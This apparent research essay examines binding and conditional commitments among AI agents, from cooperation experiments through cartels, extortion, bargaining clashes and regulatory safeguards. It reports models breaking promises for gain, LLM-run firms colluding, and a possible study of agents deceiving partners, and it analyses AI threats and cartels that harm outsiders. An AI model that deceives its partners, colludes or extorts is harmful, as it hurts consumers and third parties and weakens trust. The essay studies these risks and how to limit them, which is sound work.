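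*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models readily break public promises when doing so benefits them. However, the researchers assigned the models their announcements, and a model may take an agreement more seriously if it negotiated the terms itself.

Enforcement also has limits when the contract covers only part of what matters. Self-interested models under a code contract cooperated 82% of the time, but many then chose low effort, so only 39% of games ended well. When Huang and colleagues removed the effort choice, the gap between self-interested and group-minded models shrank from 60 percentage points to 16. They also prove that no contract can close such gaps completely, but the proof assumes most of this conclusion: that under every available contract, there are some situations in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium.

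In a second experiment, agents shared a fishery for several months and could adopt rules by majority vote. They tended to set catch limits well below what the fish stock could sustain. Where the stock grew at a predictable rate, enforced contracts led to a lower total catch than ordinary discussion did. The agents renegotiated clearly inefficient contracts in only 12% of the rounds in which they could have improved them, so a binding agreement can keep a mistake in place.

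### Earlier experiments with learning agents

Researchers studied contracts among other AI agents before they studied them among language models. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) used reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. One agent proposed a contract that transferred rewards between agents according to their behaviour, and any other agent could veto it.

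Their theorem is stronger than the one in CoopEval. If agents can observe everything and choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff, which rules out universal defection in a social dilemma. The result holds because the proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps the whole gain, so it wants that gain to be as large as possible. In the ten-agent game, the proposer would end with 21.0 and the other nine with 1.0 each. The result can fail if two or more agents may make proposals, because an agent can then use its own proposal to improve its bargaining position. It therefore doesn't carry over to a process like CoopEval's, where everyone proposes.

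Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation at every size. Standard training worked less well with four or eight agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. The researchers solved this by training the agents first to act under randomly chosen contracts, and then to propose and accept them. In the second stage, acceptance depended on two randomly chosen agents instead of the whole group. This was meant to help the agents explore, probably because a contract that needs seven acceptances would rarely take effect while the agents are still learning. Unlike these agents, language models can read a contract before they have any experience of it.

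### Larger groups, unequal members and refund bonuses

None of the unanimous agreements in these language-model experiments had more than three members, and the results allow very different guesses about groups of ten. In three-player groups, all three delegated 47% of the time, which is what would happen if each delegated independently 78% of the time. At that rate, ten agents would all delegate only about 8% of the time. But success under a unanimity rule depends mostly on the least reliable member, and the models that did best under selection almost always delegated. A group made up only of those models might succeed with ten or more members.

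Researchers have already run experiments with larger groups, but without conditional promises. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses ten agents and a return of 0.3 per contributed unit, as in the ten-agent game, and runs for ten rounds. It varies whether the agents' behaviour is public and whether they know when the game will end. Adding a mediator that contributes only if all ten agents delegate to it would test the theory directly.

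Other experiments include a threshold but no assurance contract. In one game from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten agents who may not communicate contribute towards a target they can't see. A project starts paying once their total contributions across rounds reach the target, but the rules provide no refund before then. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game in which a group that misses its target has a 50% chance of losing all its savings. This risk gives agents a reason to contribute, but they can't make their contributions conditional on anyone else's.

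Unequal thresholds are also untested. Every player in CoopEval's games gains from full cooperation, and its mediators respond only to the number of players that delegate. The experiments therefore don't show whether models would leave out a member that gains nothing, or whether they would exaggerate their thresholds when reporting them to a mechanism like Reischmann and Oechssler's.

None of these experiments offered a refund bonus either, which might persuade a model to delegate when it is unsure about its partners. A bonus would probably have less effect on GPT-4o, which sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

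The newest models in these experiments are from the GPT-5.4 generation. Stronger models released since then should make fewer mistakes like GPT-4o's, but they may also be better at finding gaps in a contract. Tewolde says that he and his colleagues are now studying whether stronger agents still cooperate with each other, and whether they exploit weaker agents or deceive their partners.

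## How the same commitments can serve cartels and threats

In theory and experiments so far, researchers have mostly judged an agreement by what its members earn. But a promise to cooperate only if everyone else does works just as well when the members gain by harming people outside the group.

### Three firms that cut output together

*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* includes a cartel among its examples. Three firms make the same product at a cost of 1 per unit, and

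price = 4 − total output.

Without an agreement, each firm produces 0.75 units, its most profitable output given what the other two produce. All three would earn more if each cut its output to 0.5. But if two firms cut regardless, the third could raise its output to 1 and earn 1.0, more than the 0.75 it would get by joining them. The promise "I cut output only if you both do" removes this temptation, because a firm that refuses faces two rivals producing 0.75 each and earns 0.56, the same as without an agreement.

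| | No agreement | All three cut |
|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Price | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| Profit per firm | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Consumer surplus | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| Total profit plus consumer surplus | 4.22 | 3.38 |

Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, falls by 1.41. The firms together gain only 0.56, so consumers lose two and a half times as much as the firms gain.

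Heitzig describes the cut in output as a contribution to a club good, which benefits only the members of a group. His second theorem applies to it, so some ways of sharing the cut are stable against any group of firms leaving together. Customers are not players in the game, so their losses don't affect this result.

In one respect, this cartel is more stable than the ten-agent game, where an agent may refuse to sign in the hope that the other nine will go ahead. If only two of the firms cut output, the third can expand and take some of their sales. The two then earn less than they would with no agreement, so they have no reason to continue without the third. (In Heitzig's version, where no firm can produce more than 0.75, two firms can gain by themselves.) The cartel is more vulnerable to newcomers. If a fourth firm with the same costs entered and produced 0.75, the price would fall back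 to 1.75 and the three members would earn only 0.38 each.

Software can also raise prices without any contract. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) cites a study of German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. The algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. A binding contract could also raise prices in markets where firms would otherwise undercut each other.

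### Paying to avoid harm

A threat has to be conditional, because a victim who will suffer the harm anyway gains nothing by giving in. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give an example in which two players each get 2 if neither can commit. If the second player can commit, it binds itself to an action that leaves both with 0, unless the first player switches to an option that gives the first player 1 and the second 3. The first player prefers 1 to 0, so it gives in, and the second player never has to carry out the threat. The first player could have ignored a threat that wasn't binding, since carrying it out would reduce the second player's payoff from 2 to 0.

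The victim also has to believe that paying will help. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay, is more effective if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the data. A commitment device that makes honest trades safer can therefore also make extortion more profitable.

A threat works by pushing whoever refuses below the payoff they would get without an agreement. Heitzig's mechanism doesn't allow this. A threat can take the form of a subsidy. In an example from *Game Manipulators* (2023), two players would each get 10 if left alone. An outsider demands a fee of 3 from the first player and threatens, if it refuses, to pay it 2 whenever it makes a certain move. The subsidy would make that move the first player's best choice, and the second player's response would leave the first with only 6, including the subsidy. The first player therefore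 pays the fee and is left with 7.

### Commitments made in haste

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a June 2026 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni describes how two agents that can both make binding demands may end up in conflict. Before they bargain, each decides whether to bind itself, for example to never accept less than half, and how much to learn about the other's commitments before doing so. Each eventually chooses a program to bargain for it. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of a resource, each agent carries out its plan for failed talks, which may be to fight.

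An agent can gain by committing early if the other agent hears about it and gives way, so both have a reason to hurry. Either agent can protect itself by blocking information about the other's commitments, since a demand it doesn't know about can't influence it. But if both do this, each commits without knowing what the other has committed to. DiGiovanni therefore doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium.

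*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates such a clash with two countries that dispute a territory worth 100. Each would lose 50 in a war. A country that could be sure of half the territory has reason to demand all of it only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to give way. If both are that confident, both demand everything and they go to war.

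The proposed remedy is for each country to add a promise to replace war with a less harmful outcome if the other has promised the same. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, both countries have an incentive to do this. The promises guarantee each country at least 0, the payoff from surrendering the whole territory, instead of −50. The argument depends on the countries bargaining as they would have if failure still meant war. If they demanded more because failure had become less harmful, they would clash more often.

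Unanimous contracts are safer in this respect. If five of the ten agents sign one contract and five sign another, and each contract requires all ten, both lapse and every agent keeps the 1.0 it would have had without an agreement. The agents miss out on a possible gain, as they do when they bargain too hard over shares. Haste is most dangerous when the agents have bound themselves to do harm if the talks fail.

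### Publishing contracts and letting outsiders object

One possible safeguard is to publish every contract among agents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested public rules on pairs of language models that ran competing firms. The firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and could collude by dividing the products between them. Without rules against this, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban in the models' instructions gave no reliable improvement. In a third version, the researchers published a schedule of penalties and a program applied them when market results showed signs of collusion, which reduced severe collusion to 5.6%. The penalties seem to have mattered more than the wording of the rules, and the program could detect collusion without a contract to read.

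Publishing the prices that firms actually charge can help a cartel. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish individual firms' actual prices for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that prices rose by 15–20% within a year of the first publication, while annual inflation was only 1–2%. Higher demand was an unlikely cause, because in 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its capacity. Albaek and colleagues think publication made it easier for firms to notice each other's secret discounts, which had kept prices down. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996. For contracts among agents, this suggests publishing the terms but showing each member's sales data only to a regulator.

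US shipping law combines publication with a right to object. Competing ocean carriers must file many kinds of agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 40303. Content requirements* and nearby sections, the Commission must send a notice for publication within a week and ask interested people for information. Unless the Commission rejects the filing or asks for more details, the agreement usually takes effect after 45 days and is then exempt from antitrust law.

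The antitrust scholar Erika Douglas criticised this system before a US House subcommittee in March 2026. She said the Federal Maritime Commission had 360 agreements on file and had never brought a case against ocean carriers (Douglas 2026, *Prepared Statement of Erika M. Douglas*). Three alliances carried about 89% to 95% of trade on the Atlantic and Pacific routes. Douglas argues that the system could let illegal conduct go unchecked, but she does not claim that these facts prove any. One agreement took effect automatically in November 2020. It now has 21 member carriers and lets them form common positions on policy and legal questions. The Commission began investigating it in June 2025, according to the *World Shipping Council Agreement* order.

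A unanimous contract fails if one member does nothing, but a filed shipping agreement takes effect if outsiders and the regulator do nothing. Giving every outsider a veto would go too far, because in a large population somebody would object to almost anything. A more selective rule would make members compensate the people they harm. The three firms could not pay consumers 1.41 out of a gain of 0.56, but the members of an agreement that created more value than it destroyed could pay the compensation. An independent party would still have to estimate the losses.

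### Limiting what agents may promise

Hammond and colleagues suggest specifying where agents may make binding commitments and of what kinds. Bans on commitments about particular subjects are the easiest to apply. For example, members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to require human oversight of nuclear strategy decisions. Bans on a particular form of promise work poorly, because "I cut output only if you all do" could describe either a cartel or an agreement to reduce pollution. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives a common definition of collusion as several actors jointly breaking rules or norms to gain at others' expense. To apply this definition, a regulator has to know who loses from the agreement, which the contract may not reveal.

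A rule could instead forbid commitments that leave a refuser worse off than if nobody had made a commitment. That would prohibit the threat in Harrenstein and colleagues' example. The threat in *Game Manipulators* would be harder to identify because its terms offer only a subsidy, so the regulator would have to work out how both players would respond. The rule would also prohibit useful deterrents, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) notes that the political scientist Steven Brams distinguishes deterrent threats from compellent ones, which try to force someone to act. Agents could still bind themselves never to pay extortionists, which gives extortionists less reason to threaten them.

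In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä suggests that agents could jointly fund an arbitrator, a much more capable system that checks whether they intend to keep their commitments. The arbitrator could refuse to certify threats. But Leskelä expects it to be expensive, and the agents might not gain enough from it to keep paying.

Another approach is to limit how tightly members can bind each other. US law requires a shipping conference, a group of carriers with common rates, to let members leave without penalty on reasonable notice. The conference also cannot require more than five days' notice from a member that wants to depart from an agreed rate. These rules may not weaken a cartel much, because the notice warns the other members. If one of the three firms announced that it would raise its output, the other two could return to 0.75 at the same time, and the first firm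 would gain nothing.

Secrecy is probably more effective. The same law bars carriers' agreements from requiring members to reveal confidential terms negotiated with customers. Douglas says that changes in 1998, which made such private contracts much easier, brought more price competition. This fits the Danish experience, where prices rose after secret discounts became visible.

### Letting owners cancel

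Hammond and colleagues want people to remain able to intervene in high-stakes decisions. One of their examples is Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to ensure a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. The system made retaliation more credible, but a false alarm could have been disastrous. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some commitments are credible only if people cannot intervene, which gives owners a reason to give up control.

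Harrenstein and colleagues consider only commitments that nobody can break, on the intuition that being able to break a commitment "fatally undermines" its credibility. That seems too pessimistic for some contracts, because the owner that cancels doesn't always gain. In the ten-agent game, an owner that could take back only its own agent's unit would end with 3.7 instead of 3.0. Every owner would then want to cancel, and the contract would be worthless. But if any cancellation returned all ten units, the owner that cancelled would end with only 1.0, so it would need some other reason to cancel.

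The other signers still lose something. If each owner has a 5% chance of cancelling, the contract stays in force about 60% of the time, and members end with 2.2 on average instead of 3.0. The design also works only while contributions can be returned, and developers that have held back from a risky activity for a year cannot get that year back.

The power to cancel weakens threats more than it weakens mutual promises. In Harrenstein and colleagues' example, once the victim has refused, the threatening player's owner can cancel the threat and end with 2, or let it go ahead and end with 0. A victim that expects the owner to cancel has no reason to pay. A cartel doesn't have this weakness, because each firm's owner earns 0.75 by leaving the contract in place and 0.56 by ending it. Letting owners cancel therefore protects against threats and mistakes, but not against cartels. To stop a cartel,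 somebody who doesn't profit from it, such as a competition authority, needs the power to cancel.

An owner that wanted to make threats would try to give up its power to cancel, so regulators would have to prevent this. People with this power may also fail to use it. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted its assessment.

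### Agreements that protect outsiders

Making binding promises harder would also block some valuable agreements, such as those that prevent wars and so protect many people who never signed them. Dafoe and colleagues cite research arguing that rational parties fail to cooperate only because of problems with information or commitment, and that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding such commitment problems. Leskelä adds that rivals who cannot make enforceable agreements keep spending on arms races even when they don't fight.

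Heitzig shows how such promises could fit together using the package that seven governments agreed at a 1978 summit in Bonn. In his reconstruction, the United States would reduce oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would do so if Germany stimulated its economy, and Germany would do so if Britain cut tariffs. Other promises linked Britain, Japan and Canada back to the United States. If any government had withdrawn, all but two of the concessions would have lapsed. Six conditional promises and two unconditional ones would have produced the same result as the summit, although the governments did not use his mechanism.

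The three firms' contract could benefit society if each unit they produce also causes pollution that harms people who neither make nor buy the product. The contract cuts total output by 0.75 units and costs firms and consumers a combined 0.84. If the pollution from each unit does more than 1.125 of harm, the contract leaves society better off overall, even though consumers still pay more.

AI developers that agree to hold back a risky system are in a similar position. Their customers get less, and a competition authority might view their agreement as one among rivals to limit output, which Douglas describes as a classic antitrust concern. Whether the authority should allow it depends on how much risk the system poses to everyone else, and the developers have an incentive to exaggerate that risk if holding back also raises their profits.
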